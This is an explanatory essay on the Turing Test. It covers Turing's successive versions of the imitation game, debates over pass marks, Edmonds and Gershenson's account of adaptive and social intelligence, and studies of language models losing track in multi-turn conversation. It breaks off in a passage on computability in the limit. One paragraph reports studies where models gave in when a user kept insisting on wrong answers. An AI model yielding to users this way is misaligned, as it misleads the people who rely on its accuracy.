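# The Turing Test as a measure of machine intelligence: interaction, human-likeness and general intelligence

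## What Turing proposed and what counts as passing

The Turing Test is a test of machine intelligence that the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 as the "imitation game". A human interrogator questions hidden witnesses by text and judges whether each is a person or a machine. A machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably identify it, though Turing left the exact standard open. Philosophers and computer scientists still disagree about what passing would prove.

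Two kinds of program come up throughout that debate. ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, is a chatbot that follows hand-written rules. Its best-known version imitates a psychotherapist, looking for certain words in what the user types and returning a scripted reply. Some users still credited it with human qualities, and the habit of reading a mind into a simple program is now called the "ELIZA effect". A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue text, and usually trained further to hold conversations. It generates each reply from its instructions and the conversation so far, instead of using a script. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reported that models of this kind were the first to pass the test in its stricter form, with two witnesses.

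### The game of 1950

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, opened with the question "Can machines think?" and put it aside within a paragraph. Answering it would require definitions of "machine" and "think", and taking those from ordinary usage would mean settling the matter by opinion poll, which Turing thought absurd. He proposed replacing the question with a closely related one about what would happen in a game. Later in the paper, he called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

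In the first version of the game, all the players are human. A man (A) and a woman (B) answer questions from an interrogator (C) in another room. The interrogator knows them only as X and Y and must say at the end which is which. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly. If asked about the length of his hair, he may describe a woman's haircut. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth. Insisting that she is the real woman helps little, because the man can type the same thing.

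A machine then takes the man's part. Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with the question of whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" in this game as in the game between a man and a woman. Some commentators take this wording to mean that the machine must pass for a woman. Jack Copeland, introducing the paper in *The Essential Turing* (2004), thinks this unlikely. Further on in the paper, Turing gives the part of B to a man, and in a broadcast two years later he has the machine pretend to be a man.

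The witnesses answer in typescript, ideally over a teleprinter, so that the interrogator cannot judge them by their voices. Turing also wanted to draw "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities of a man". Artificial skin would not make a machine any better at thinking, and he saw no more sense in penalising a machine for failing at beauty competitions than in penalising a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. Witnesses may boast of their looks or strength, but the interrogator cannot demand a demonstration. Text hardly limits what the interrogator can test, since people can put almost any subject into questions and answers. In Turing's examples, the interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a sum and a move in a chess endgame.

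Turing allowed only digital computers in the game, and he asked whether imaginable computers could do well, not whether those of 1950 could. Limiting the game to digital computers excludes less than it seems to, because a digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any machine that moves in jumps between distinct states. A question about all such machines therefore reduces to a question about one digital computer with adequate storage, speed and programming.

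### Chess in 1948, a jury in 1952

Turing had described a smaller game two years earlier, at the end of a report for the National Physical Laboratory that was not published in his lifetime. *Turing's First Imitation Game* (Temtsin and Bartneck, 2026) examines it closely. The machine is a "paper machine", a set of written rules for playing chess that a human operator follows by hand. A rather poor player in one room exchanges moves with either a second poor player or the operator in another. Turing wrote that the first player "may find it quite difficult to tell which he is playing". He added that this was an idealised form of an experiment he had actually done.

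Turing did not explain why he chose poor players. Temtsin and Bartneck point to research which found that weaker players choose moves mainly by searching through possibilities, while stronger ones rely more on recognising familiar positions. A poor player therefore works more like the paper machine, and on this reading the game tests how closely a person can come to resemble a machine as well as how closely a machine can resemble a person. Turing wrote in the same report that a man approximates a machine when he concentrates and shuts out distractions, which fits this reading. But the chess research came decades later, and a simpler explanation would also work. A program that plays "a not very bad game" needs human players of about its own strength for a close comparison.

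*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) argues that Turing replaced chess with conversation because of his critics. In 1949, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi objected to talk of thinking machines. Turing's opponents dismissed chess as rule-bound and demanded that a machine master human language. If Gonçalves is right, Turing adopted open conversation as a concession to people who doubted that a machine could ever manage it.

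The last version comes from *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952), a BBC radio discussion that also included Jefferson and the mathematician Max Newman. A jury replaces the lone interrogator and questions one hidden witness at a time. The jurors judge "quite a number of times", and the witness is sometimes a real man. The machine passes if a "considerable proportion" of the jury is "taken in by the pretence", but Turing did not specify the proportion. He wanted jurors who were not experts on machines. They could ask anything, as the philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, and the machine could use "all sorts of tricks" to seem more like a man.

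### One witness or two

The 1950 game is a three-party test in which an interrogator questions one human and one machine and must say which is the human. The 1952 jury game is a two-party test in which the interrogator questions a single witness and must say whether it is human. The chess game also has a single opponent at a time. The 1950 paper also mentions a two-party form, with "player B omitted", which Turing compared to the viva voce, an oral examination that shows whether a student has understood something or merely memorised it.

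In a two-party game, the interrogator has only one witness, so they must compare its replies with a general idea of how people write, and they don't know how many of the witnesses are machines. This makes the raw result hard to interpret. If interrogators judge a machine to be human in 60% of games, and judge real people to be human equally often, they cannot tell the two apart. If they instead judge real people to be human 90% of the time, they can tell them apart fairly well, and the machine's 60% mostly reflects a readiness to say "human". An interrogator who always said "human" would give the machine a perfect score. Turing warned of the opposite habit in 1952, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, saying that jurors afraid of the embarrassment of being fooled might answer "machine" every time "without proper consideration".

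In a three-party test, the interrogator cannot call both witnesses human or both machines, because exactly one is a machine. The interrogator can also compare the machine with a real person. Jones and Bergen conclude that a machine that does well in a two-party test is easily mistaken for a human, while one that interrogators choose as the human half the time in a three-party test is indistinguishable from a human. This stronger conclusion applies only to the interrogators, machine and people tested, and to the time the interrogators had.

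### Scoring

The usual measure for the three-party test is the win rate *w*, the share of games in which the interrogator picks the machine as the human. The interrogator must pick one of the two witnesses, so they are right in the remaining 1 − *w* of games.

The best-known number in the 1950 paper is a prediction. Turing believed that in about fifty years computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. In terms of the win rate:

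1 − *w* ≤ 0.70, so *w* ≥ 0.30.

If the interrogator does no better than guessing, then 1 − *w* = 0.50, so the machine's win rate *w* is also 0.50. That is a much higher standard than 30%. A machine that wins 30% of its games loses the other 70%, so interrogators can often tell it from a person.

Some have taken the 30% in Turing's prediction as a pass mark. In 2014 the organisers of an event for the sixtieth anniversary of his death announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed after it fooled 33% of the judges. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) notes that later interpreters often cite a similar mark, requiring that interrogators be right in no more than 67% to 70% of cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, Turing fixed the percentage, the time and the number of exchanges only for his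 prediction, and all three can be adjusted in the test itself. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) calls the 30% mark arbitrary and prefers 50%.

The evidence favours reading the 30% figure only as a forecast. Turing introduced it with "I believe that in about fifty years' time", among other guesses about the end of the century. In the 1952 broadcast, IEEE Spectrum reports, he said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. If he had counted a 30% win rate as success, he would have been predicting success for about 2000 in one place and for after 2050 in the other. He may have changed his mind in between, but it is simpler to suppose that the forecast described an intermediate stage.

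The 50% mark is not in Turing's text either. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, follow Copeland in taking the standard from Turing's own question, which was whether interrogators decide wrongly as often when the machine plays as when a man and a woman play. Let *m* be the share of man-and-woman games in which the interrogator decides wrongly. The machine then passes if *w* is at least as large as *m*. If men fool interrogators in 35% of games, the machine must do so in at least 35%. The advantage of this standard is that it compares the machine with a man who is also pretending, whereas the 50% mark compares it with a human who need only be honest. However, the experimenter has to run both games, which doubles the work, and *m* may vary with the people who play. Most experimenters have used 50%, which is easier to apply and has a plain meaning.

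A win rate well above 50% implies that the machine and the humans differ in some way that interrogators respond to. If *w* is 0.70, anyone who reversed all the interrogators' verdicts would be right in 70% of games. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* treats such a result as a sign that something went wrong with the experiment. Jones and Bergen count it as a stronger pass, because they argue that human witnesses also vary in how human they seem and a machine can come out ahead of most of them. Turing required only that interrogators err as often, so a machine that exceeds this standard still passes.

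A win rate of 50% can also come from interrogators who are not trying. Jones and Bergen guarded against this by including ELIZA among the witnesses. If interrogators spot ELIZA far more often than chance, they are paying attention and the set-up can reveal a difference where there is one. The number of games also matters, because five wins in ten are compatible with a true win rate of about 20% to 80%, and fifty wins in a hundred with one of about 40% to 60%. Turing specified neither a number of games nor a time limit. The five minutes come from his forecast, although many experimenters, including Jones and Bergen, have adopted them as the standard length.

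Gonçalves would regard much of this as beside the point, because he reads the 1950 paper as a thought experiment about the power of digital computers. On his reading, the changing versions of the game are illustrations, and nobody should expect a finished protocol. The text is loose enough to support this. But Turing also imagined using a number of interrogators and compiling statistics on how often they were right, and he wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century "and then doing the experiment described". He seems to have had a real experiment in mind and to have left its details to others.

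### What a pass would establish

A condition is sufficient for thinking if everything that meets it thinks, and necessary if everything that thinks meets it. Copeland gives the example of spontaneous breathing, which is sufficient for a person to be alive but not necessary, since a person can be alive without it.

A pass is evidence of intelligence, though not proof, if intelligent machines are more likely to pass than unintelligent ones. The higher the ratio of these two probabilities, the stronger the evidence. Suppose that 80% of intelligent machines would pass and 8% of unintelligent ones. A pass then multiplies the odds that a machine is intelligent by ten, so odds of 1 to 20 would become 1 to 2, a probability of one third. If 40% of unintelligent machines could pass, the same result would only double the odds.

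Turing did not think a machine had to pass the test to count as thinking. He granted that a machine might think very differently from a person and fail for that reason. He was therefore not defining thinking, since a definition would have to cover every thinker, and in 1952 he said he did not want to give one. Several well-known accounts nevertheless describe the test as his definition of intelligence.

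Turing's positive claim is less certain. He called the game a "criterion for 'thinking'", which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science takes to mean a sufficient condition. Copeland says that success is "arguably" sufficient, and reads Turing as making a claim about machines in the actual world, not every conceivable machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets him as claiming only that a pass gives us good grounds to suppose that a machine has intelligence of our kind. The philosopher James Moor proposed in 1976 that success is inductive evidence, to be weighed like other evidence.

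Turing's defence of the test is most consistent with the more modest readings. Jefferson had insisted that a machine must feel what it writes before anyone could call it the equal of a brain. Turing answered that nobody can check this even for other people. A person could believe that they alone think, but "it is usual to have the polite convention that everyone thinks". People accept this about one another without proof, because of what others say and do, and Turing asked them to accept it about a machine that did as well in conversation.

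## Interaction: adapting to the person who asks the questions

A static benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Anyone can rerun it and compare the scores. But a system can do well on it because its training data included similar questions, and an odd answer to one question doesn't affect the next. In a Turing Test, the interrogator reads each reply before deciding what to ask next. Jones and Bergen call the test "flexible, interactive, and adversarial" because interrogators can probe any apparent weakness.

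The questioner's freedom to ask anything makes Turing Test results harder to compare. Müller and Ayesh (2012), in *Revisiting Turing and His Test*, write that a crucial part of the intelligence AI researchers seek is the ability to act successfully in an environment that nobody could fully predict at design time. They add that the more complex and changeable the environment is, the harder it becomes to build a benchmark for it. The questioner is an environment of this kind. Two machines will not face the same questions, so experimenters need many games to rank them.

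### What the witness has to pick up

Edmonds and Gershenson (2012), in *Learning, Social Intelligence and the Turing Test*, argue that the test is difficult mainly because the witness must adapt its replies to what this particular partner has said. They say it must adapt to the topic and style of the conversation, the interrogator's background, and the issues that matter to the interrogator. An interrogator who types short, lower-case messages will find a formal paragraph odd. A nurse and a student who ask about night shifts probably want different answers. Someone who asks about the same thing twice evidently cares about it, and a witness that changes the subject both times looks evasive.

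Edmonds and Gershenson also argue that the test gets harder the longer it lasts. Rote-learned scripts may fool somebody for a few minutes, but with more time the interrogator can return to a topic with more searching questions and check the answers against earlier ones and common knowledge.

Suppose an interrogator asks a rule-based chatbot what it did at the weekend. The word "weekend" triggers a stored reply: "Not much, my sister came round and we burnt a lasagne." A person might well have written this specific, slightly embarrassing answer. The interrogator chats about films for a few messages and then asks, "Was she annoyed about dinner?" The program finds the word "dinner" and replies, "I love Italian food! What do you like to cook?" A person would have known that "she" was the sister and that dinner was the lasagne. The programmer could add a reply about the sister's mood, but the interrogator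 might have asked where she lives or what the two of them ate instead, and every added reply gives the interrogator something new to ask about.

### Culture, and machines that have stopped learning

Edmonds and Gershenson connect the ability to adapt with the social intelligence hypothesis, which holds that the human brain benefited our ancestors mainly by letting them coordinate and build up shared knowledge. Groups could then settle in places as different as the tundra and the Kalahari. On this view, reasoning and problem-solving were by-products. Edmonds and Gershenson argue that playing chess has no selective advantage, but belonging to a society that invents such games does. If they are right, conversation tests the primary human ability, while the chess problem that Turing imagined an interrogator setting tests a by-product.

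This hypothesis is about how human brains evolved, so even if it is true, a machine might come to converse fluently in another way. Edmonds and Gershenson also argue that belonging to a human culture is a key part of social intelligence, and that engineers cannot add it to an intelligent individual they have already built. A machine would need a considerable period of acculturation, meaning social learning in context. Most of what it then knew would come from that period and not from its designers, so a machine "out of the box" would fail. They support this with a mathematical argument that a program can learn some things that no general method could design.

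Turing had similar expectations. Proudfoot (2017) describes his plan for a "child machine" that would start with very little ability and learn the rest through something like education. So Edmonds and Gershenson's claim is an objection to one way of building a machine for the test, and Turing did not favour that way.

Finally, they distinguish a system that keeps learning from one that has stopped. Once a system has absorbed a culture, they write, somebody could "compile" the result into a fixed program, which nobody would have designed in any meaningful sense but which would no longer learn. This program might pass a single short test. In a longer one, the witness also has to learn from the conversation itself, because later questions will refer back to it.

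Edmonds and Gershenson compare the compiled machine with a person who can no longer form new memories but keeps the old ones. Such people seem normal at first, but over a longer period the memory problem becomes apparent, for example when they ask something their partner has already answered. Edmonds and Gershenson admit that such a person might still pass if the interrogators knew that people with this condition could be among the witnesses, but say that anyone could distinguish them from a healthy adult.

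The comparison explains how a machine could pass a short test and fail a long one. It is also a reason not to treat the long test as a test of intelligence in general, since a person who cannot form new memories can still think. Edmonds and Gershenson can accept this, because they deny that general intelligence exists and describe the test as detecting normal human intelligence, which even a person with influenza might fail to show.

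### The long-term Turing Test

Edmonds (1999) had earlier proposed a "long-term Turing Test" that would expose a compiled machine. The candidate must keep up its performance over a reasonable period, with breaks in which it and the interrogator interact with the rest of the world. In *The Constructability of Artificial Intelligence (as defined by the Turing Test)*, Edmonds argued that Turing's game tests whether a machine can fill a social role, and that a machine could probably not learn to do so without a long period of training on the spot.

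The breaks matter as much as the length because an interrogator can go away, check something the witness said, and return with new questions. If the witness claimed to be looking forward to a football match on Saturday, the interrogator can ask on Sunday what it thought of the second half. The witness also needs a believable past and knowledge of social conventions. Much of this is specific to human beings and their societies, so nobody could work it out from general principles.

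Crisp (2001), in *Edmonds: Constructibility of AI*, a commentary that quotes the paper at length, points out that "a reasonable period" is open to debate. On a strict reading, a candidate would have to keep passing for years, and with everybody. Basto, in *Re: Edmonds: Constructibility of AI*, objects instead that people can soon see that somebody has some intelligence, and that a longer acquaintance mainly shows how much. This seems right about people, but the first few minutes with a machine are less informative because a script can cover them.

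Edmonds also concluded, less convincingly, that it would be problematic to call a machine's intelligence artificial if the machine got most of its abilities from living among people. His example was a human embryo that scientists assemble molecule by molecule and that then grows up normally. The adult would pass the test, but would hardly be an artificial intelligence. The example relies on the embryo being human from the start. A computer that learned from people for twenty years would still be a computer, and calling its intelligence artificial would not affect whether it passed.

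### Is a language model a compiled machine?

A language model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine which word it is likely to produce next. Developers set them during training and normally leave them unchanged afterwards, so talking to a model does not alter them. In Edmonds and Gershenson's terms, the model is therefore a compiled system, the fixed result of a great deal of learning.

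Yet the model avoids the chatbot's mistake with the lasagne, because the sister and the lasagne are both in the text it is processing when the interrogator asks whether "she" was annoyed about dinner. A person with memory loss could do similarly well by rereading a full transcript of the conversation before every sentence they spoke, until the transcript became too long to read or somebody took it away at the end of the meeting.

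Language models face both limits. A model can process only so much text at once, and it normally starts a new conversation with no record of earlier ones. When a conversation gets too long, some systems replace the older part with a shorter version. Some products also store notes about a user and add them to the prompt in later conversations. These notes let a model refer to last week's conversation, as the long-term test requires, although the model itself does not change.

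How well this works varies. *MIRAGE* (2026) examined whether personal assistants built on language models kept using evidence from earlier in a user's history as the conversation grew and after the system compacted it. GPT-5 based its answers on the right evidence at every stage for 76 of 100 questions. Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller model, stopped using the right evidence for 26 questions when the conversation was long but used it again after compaction, so it sometimes did better with a shortened history than with the full one. GPT-5 also used a search tool in a quarter of its recorded calls after compaction, much as a human witness might look up an old conversation before replying.

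Training on human text may or may not count as the immersion that Edmonds and Gershenson had in mind, but in one respect it fits their account well. A model learns how to talk about sisters or burnt dinners from an enormous amount of human writing, without anyone writing rules for it. Their prediction that a purely designed machine would fail the test has also held up, since hand-written programs such as ELIZA do far worse than these models.

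Language models also learn differently from the way Edmonds and Gershenson described. They wrote of learning in context and within a society, where a child says something and other people laugh, correct it or walk away. A model in training mostly reads what people have said to one another. Later stages of training do use people's reactions, but these are usually ratings of replies, and the model does not share a life with the people who give them. In their experiment, Jones and Bergen used the prompts to supply some of the knowledge that students had from living in the same place. They included news from after the models' training ended and details the participants would have in common, such as the psychology courses offered at the students' university.

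The sociologist Harry Collins makes a stronger claim than Edmonds and Gershenson. According to Conversational Leadership's *Against Humanity's Surrender to Computers*, he argues that no computer will pass a severe Turing Test unless it is fully embedded in normal human society, and that incremental progress on current techniques will not embed it. Language models have since passed three-party tests lasting five minutes and, in a replication, fifteen. Collins could reply that fifteen minutes with a stranger is not a severe test. Edmonds and Gershenson don't need that reply, because they allowed that a compiled system might pass a short test. But their article gives the impression that even a modest pass would take years among people, and training on text turned out to be a much better substitute than that suggests.

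### How models hold up over many turns

If models use the conversation so far, it should make little difference whether a user gives them information all at once or bit by bit. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested this by splitting 600 tasks from existing benchmarks into pieces. In one task, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour but two melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to have 60. In the conversational version, the model is first told only that the user wants to know when Jay will be ready for a snowball fight. Another language model, playing the user, then supplies at most one more fact per message. A model that has not yet been told about the melting might answer three hours, and would then have to change its answer to five.

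Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on tasks ranging from writing code to summarising documents. They ran each model ten times per task in each condition, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. Performance fell by 39% on average when the facts came one at a time. Models that received all the pieces in a single message kept 95% of their original performance, so missing information does not explain the drop. In a smaller experiment with two models, spreading the facts over just two messages was enough to lower performance.

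The average hides the more interesting part of the result. For each task, Laban and colleagues measured a model's aptitude *A* as its 90th-percentile score over repeated runs, and its unreliability *U* as the distance between good and bad runs:

*U* = 90th percentile − 10th percentile.

In conversation, *A* fell by 16% while *U* rose by 112%. A model could still solve many of the tasks on a good run, but with the same facts it might score 50 points lower on a bad one. Laban and colleagues found that models tend to propose a full solution too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then keep relying on their own wrong answers. They also give too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to those in the middle. Repeating all the facts at the end raised GPT-4o's score from 59% to 77% on four of the tasks, still below the 93% it scored when it had the whole task from the start.

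These findings bear on Edmonds and Gershenson's definition of learning. They define one kind of learner as a computational process together with a set of data, which the process updates with each new piece of information so that the data become at least as adequate as before. A model with fixed weights and a growing transcript has both parts, but it does not reliably meet the adequacy condition, because its own mistakes also enter the transcript and make later replies worse. People also learn things that are wrong, and Edmonds and Gershenson acknowledge that their definition leaves out some real learning processes. Still, an interrogator is likely to notice when a witness ignores a correction.

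Researchers disagree about the cause. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) say that the models have the necessary capability but misunderstand what the user wants. This is hardly a defence in a Turing Test, since Edmonds and Gershenson think that working out what a partner wants is part of the test. But it does suggest that the weakness can be fixed. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2026) reports a training method that starts with short conversations, moves on to longer ones, and rewards a model for holding back when it cannot yet answer. Performance on tasks like those of Laban and colleagues rose from 62.6% to 75.1%.

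Laban and colleagues tested models that are now old. Their paper won an award at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. In *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*, Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026) mention concerns about the models' age but consider the conclusions still relevant. A retest in early 2026 supports those conclusions. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the drop in accuracy had shrunk only from 39% to 33%, although some models lost just 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

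*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) found smaller losses with a different kind of task. A simulated user gave ten models 750 questions, each requiring several facts to answer, one clue at a time. Scores fell by 17% when the models relied on their own knowledge. When the models could also use documents from a search system, scores fell by 11.7% if the system searched with everything the user had said and by 16.3% if it used only the latest message. Edmonds and Gershenson would expect the larger loss when the search ignores earlier messages.

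Another benchmark shows much faster progress. *MultiChallenge* (2025) gives a model a conversation of up to ten turns and has it write the next reply. The model may need to follow an instruction from the first message, remember something the user mentioned in passing, revise a document through several versions, or stay consistent with its earlier replies. In January 2025, every leading model scored below 50%. Scale Labs, which runs the benchmark, now lists GPT 6.1 Sol at 82% and Gemini 4 Argon at 79%.

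Part of this rise may come from how Scale built the benchmark. According to Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge*, the makers kept only conversations that at least three of six leading models of the time failed, which guaranteed low scores at first. They have since revised 54 of the tasks and changed the model that marks the answers. Gupta, Siegel and Ayestaran (2026), in *MultiChallenge Update*, found large gains in remembering what the user had said, but models still had difficulty staying consistent with their earlier replies and editing successive versions. An interrogator who goes back over earlier answers is checking consistency. As a static benchmark, MultiChallenge tests this only in part, because every model receives the same conversation up to the last message and never has to deal with the results of its own earlier replies.

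Studies of medical conversations also found large losses, though not for every model. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the second. Follow-up questions may be harder, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison that keeps the task the same. *Stop Listening to Me!* (2026) tested whether models could decline to choose an answer when the options came one at a time instead of all together. GPT-5.2 lost only 2.3 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 16.8 for GPT-4o and 29.4 for Llama 3.1 70B. Even the largest open-weight models in the study gave in when a user kept suggesting wrong answers. These models adapted too readily to the user, and an interrogator could exploit this by insisting on something false and seeing whether the witness comes to agree.

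Models with these weaknesses can still pass a fifteen-minute test, partly because small talk seldom requires a witness to combine facts from five different messages into one correct answer. Another reason is that Laban and colleagues compared each model with itself, whereas an interrogator compares it with a person. People also forget what they were told earlier, answer too soon and defend their first guess, so an interrogator cannot identify a model by these faults if it shows them about as often as people do. A long conversation helps the interrogator only if the model loses track in ways or at moments that a person would not.

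## A test applied after the fact, without a definition of intelligence

Edmonds, quoted by Basto, called the Turing Test "a post-hoc test" that "specifies nothing about the construction process". Somebody builds a system by whatever method they like, and other people then judge what it does. An interrogator sees only the replies, so one who notices a witness losing track cannot find out whether the cause is a shortened transcript, a poor script or a tired person.

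### Rules fixed in advance

Edmonds and Gershenson contrast the test with the Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that Turing described in 1936. It has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. For each internal state and each symbol read, the table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. If the tape holds a number as a row of strokes, a machine that adds one to it needs only two rules: on a stroke, move right; on a blank, write a stroke and stop. Anyone who has the table can work out each step before the machine takes it. Edmonds and Gershenson call this a "prior" definition.

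Nobody has to write rules of this kind for intelligence before running a Turing Test. Turing wanted to allow machines whose builders had used largely experimental methods and so could not satisfactorily describe how the machines worked. He admitted only digital computers, but the test works with any design. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives a large neural network, a DNA computer and a quantum computer as examples of possible players.

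People can also use the test without agreeing on a definition of intelligence. Edmonds and Gershenson write that intelligence is here "not something to be proved but demonstrated", and that a pass cuts short possible quibbling. This is only partly true, because someone who thinks intelligence requires consciousness and someone who thinks it is skill at solving problems can agree that a machine passed and still disagree about whether it is intelligent.

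A failed test gives builders little guidance, because they learn that interrogators recognised the machine but not which part of it to change. The interrogators' reasons may help, for example if many of them noticed that the witness kept changing the subject. The Open Encyclopedia reports the objection that an all-or-nothing test cannot measure gradual progress, and replies that experimenters can vary the difficulty by choosing human players of different ages or language abilities. It adds that nobody knows whether this would help scientists get from simple chatbots to human-level AI.

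The test has no fixed marking scheme either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the pass mark, the length of the game, and the skill of the interrogator and the human witness among the things that affect how meaningful a result is. It also suggests asking interrogators for probabilities. An ordinary win rate counts an interrogator who is 51% sure the same as one who is 99% sure.

### What a pass implies about the next conversation

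A test applied after the fact covers only what a system has already done. Maguire, Moser and Maguire (2015), in *A clarification on Turing's test and its implications for machine intelligence*, prove that no finite number of questions can settle what a hidden program computes. Suppose an examiner asks a program yes-or-no questions, choosing each one based on the earlier answers, and then certifies that the program would answer every possible question correctly. A second program could give the same answers as the first except on one question the examiner didn't ask, which it gets wrong. The examiner would ask it the same questions, receive the same answers and certify it too. Asking more questions doesn't help, because there will always be another that the examiner left out.

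A program that Turing ran on the Manchester computer illustrates the difficulty. It used only 1,000 units of storage and replied to any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to predict from its replies how it would answer a number they had not tried. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (2025), a paper on what algorithms can learn from observations, makes the more general point that inferences from outward behaviour to the computation inside work only if the learner knows the system's architecture in advance. The Turing Test deliberately withholds this knowledge from the interrogator.

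Maguire and colleagues do not think this makes the test useless. They compare it with a school exam, which can never prove that a student understands the subject, because the student may by luck have memorised the answers to exactly the questions that came up. But a good exam makes this unlikely, because the student cannot predict its wide-ranging questions and successive answers depend on one another. A Turing Test is similarly hard to pass by luck when the interrogator asks about many subjects and returns to earlier answers.

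Repeating the test also reduces the role of luck. Suppose a poor program has a 10% chance of fooling any one interrogator, independently of the others. Its chance of fooling at least five out of ten is about 0.16%. The Stanford Encyclopedia argues that enough long games against skilled players can make a lucky pass as unlikely as one wishes. Repetition does not rule out a trick that works on nearly everyone, since more games would produce more wins.

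A win rate is therefore a reasonable forecast of how the same machine will do against similar interrogators under similar conditions. The forecast becomes less reliable if interrogators learn what gives the machine away, or if the developer replaces the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that a later series of games could overturn confidence in a machine if players repeatedly exposed it with the same strategy. Evidence from outside the conversation can also overturn that confidence, as in Moor's example of a machine that passed because a person was operating it by remote control.

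People face a similar uncertainty about one another, since no number of past conversations can prove that a friend will make sense tomorrow. But they know a great deal about human beings in general, and can use that knowledge to predict how a friend will behave. Two machines that have given the same replies so far may have much less in common than two people.

Inspecting the rules would not remove all uncertainty either. Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. This is the halting problem, and Edmonds and Gershenson use it to argue that learning and computation are different.

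### The limited halting problem

Their argument starts from a numbered list of all programs, *P*₁, *P*₂, *P*₃ and so on. *P*ᵢ(*j*) means program *i* running on the input *j*. It halts if it eventually finishes. The limited halting problem for a number *n* is to say which of the first *n* programs halt on each of the inputs from 0 to *n* − 1. The solution is a table *H*ₙ with a 1 for every combination that halts and a 0 for every one that runs forever.

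Take *n* = 2. Suppose that *P*₁ adds one to its input and stops, while *P*₂ stops if its input is 0 and otherwise goes round in a loop. The correct table is then:

| | Input 0 | Input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| *P*₁ | 1 | 1 |
| *P*₂ | 1 | 0 |

Each of the four entries could be 0 or 1, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible tables. One of them is correct, and a very simple program could print it. The same is true for larger *n*, where there are 2^(*n*²) possible tables, so a program that prints the correct table always exists, but finding it is difficult.

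Edmonds and Gershenson describe a learner that finds it. Besides never making its data less adequate, their learner must reach the best possible state after a finite number of rounds. For a given *n*, the procedure, slightly corrected, is:

1. Fill the table with 0s and set *s* = 1.
2. Run each of the *n* programs on each of the *n* inputs for *s* steps.
3. Wherever a program has halted, change the entry to 1.
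4. Increase *s* by 1 and go back to step 2.

Suppose *P*₁ halts after three steps on either input and *P*₂ halts after forty steps on input 0. The table contains only 0s for the first two rounds. Both entries for *P*₁ become 1 in the third round, and the first entry for *P*₂ becomes 1 in the fortieth. The table is then correct and will never change again, but nobody watching can be sure of this, because a remaining 0 might belong to a program that will halt after a million steps.

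No program can print the correct table and stop for every input *n*. To see why, suppose there were such a program, *T*. Someone could use it to write another program, *D*. Given a number *i*, *D* gets the table *H*ᵢ₊₁ from *T* and looks up whether *P*ᵢ halts on input *i*. If the entry is 1, *D* loops forever, and if it is 0, *D* stops.

*D* is itself a program, so it has some number *d* in the list. When *D* runs on the input *d*, it loops for ever if the table's entry for this case is 1, which means that *D* halts, and it halts if the entry is 0. The entry is wrong either way, so *T* cannot exist. Edmonds and Gershenson give a shorter argument that a program like *T* would solve the general halting problem, which Turing had already shown to be impossible.

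They conclude that there is a learning process whose resulting model no Turing machine can compute, and that learning is therefore different from computation.

### Converging on an answer

The proof is sound, but it does not support this conclusion in any sense that would limit computers. The learner is a program that a Turing machine could run. Edmonds and Gershenson designed every step of the learner, which needs no contact with people or anything else outside the computer.

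*T* and the learner are held to different standards of success. *T* has to stop and give a final answer, while the learner may keep correcting its answer and never has to signal that it has finished. Both would fail if they had to give a final answer. The learner is itself a designed program, so a designed program would succeed if it were allowed to keep correcting its answer.

Two papers in the same 1965 issue of *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* had already examined this difference. Gold (1965), in *Limiting recursion*, considered algorithms that produce an endless sequence of guesses. Such an algorithm solves a problem "in the limit" if, from some point on, all its guesses are correct and the same. Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, allowed a procedure to change its answer any finite number of times. Someone who always trusts the latest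 answer will make finitely many mistakes and eventually be right, but will never be sure that the latest answer is correct.

This is now known as computability in the limit. A yes-or-no question about *x* is computable in the limit if there is a program *f*, which always halts, such that

lim *f*(*x*, *s*) = 1 as *s* → ∞ if the answer is yes, and 0 if it is no.

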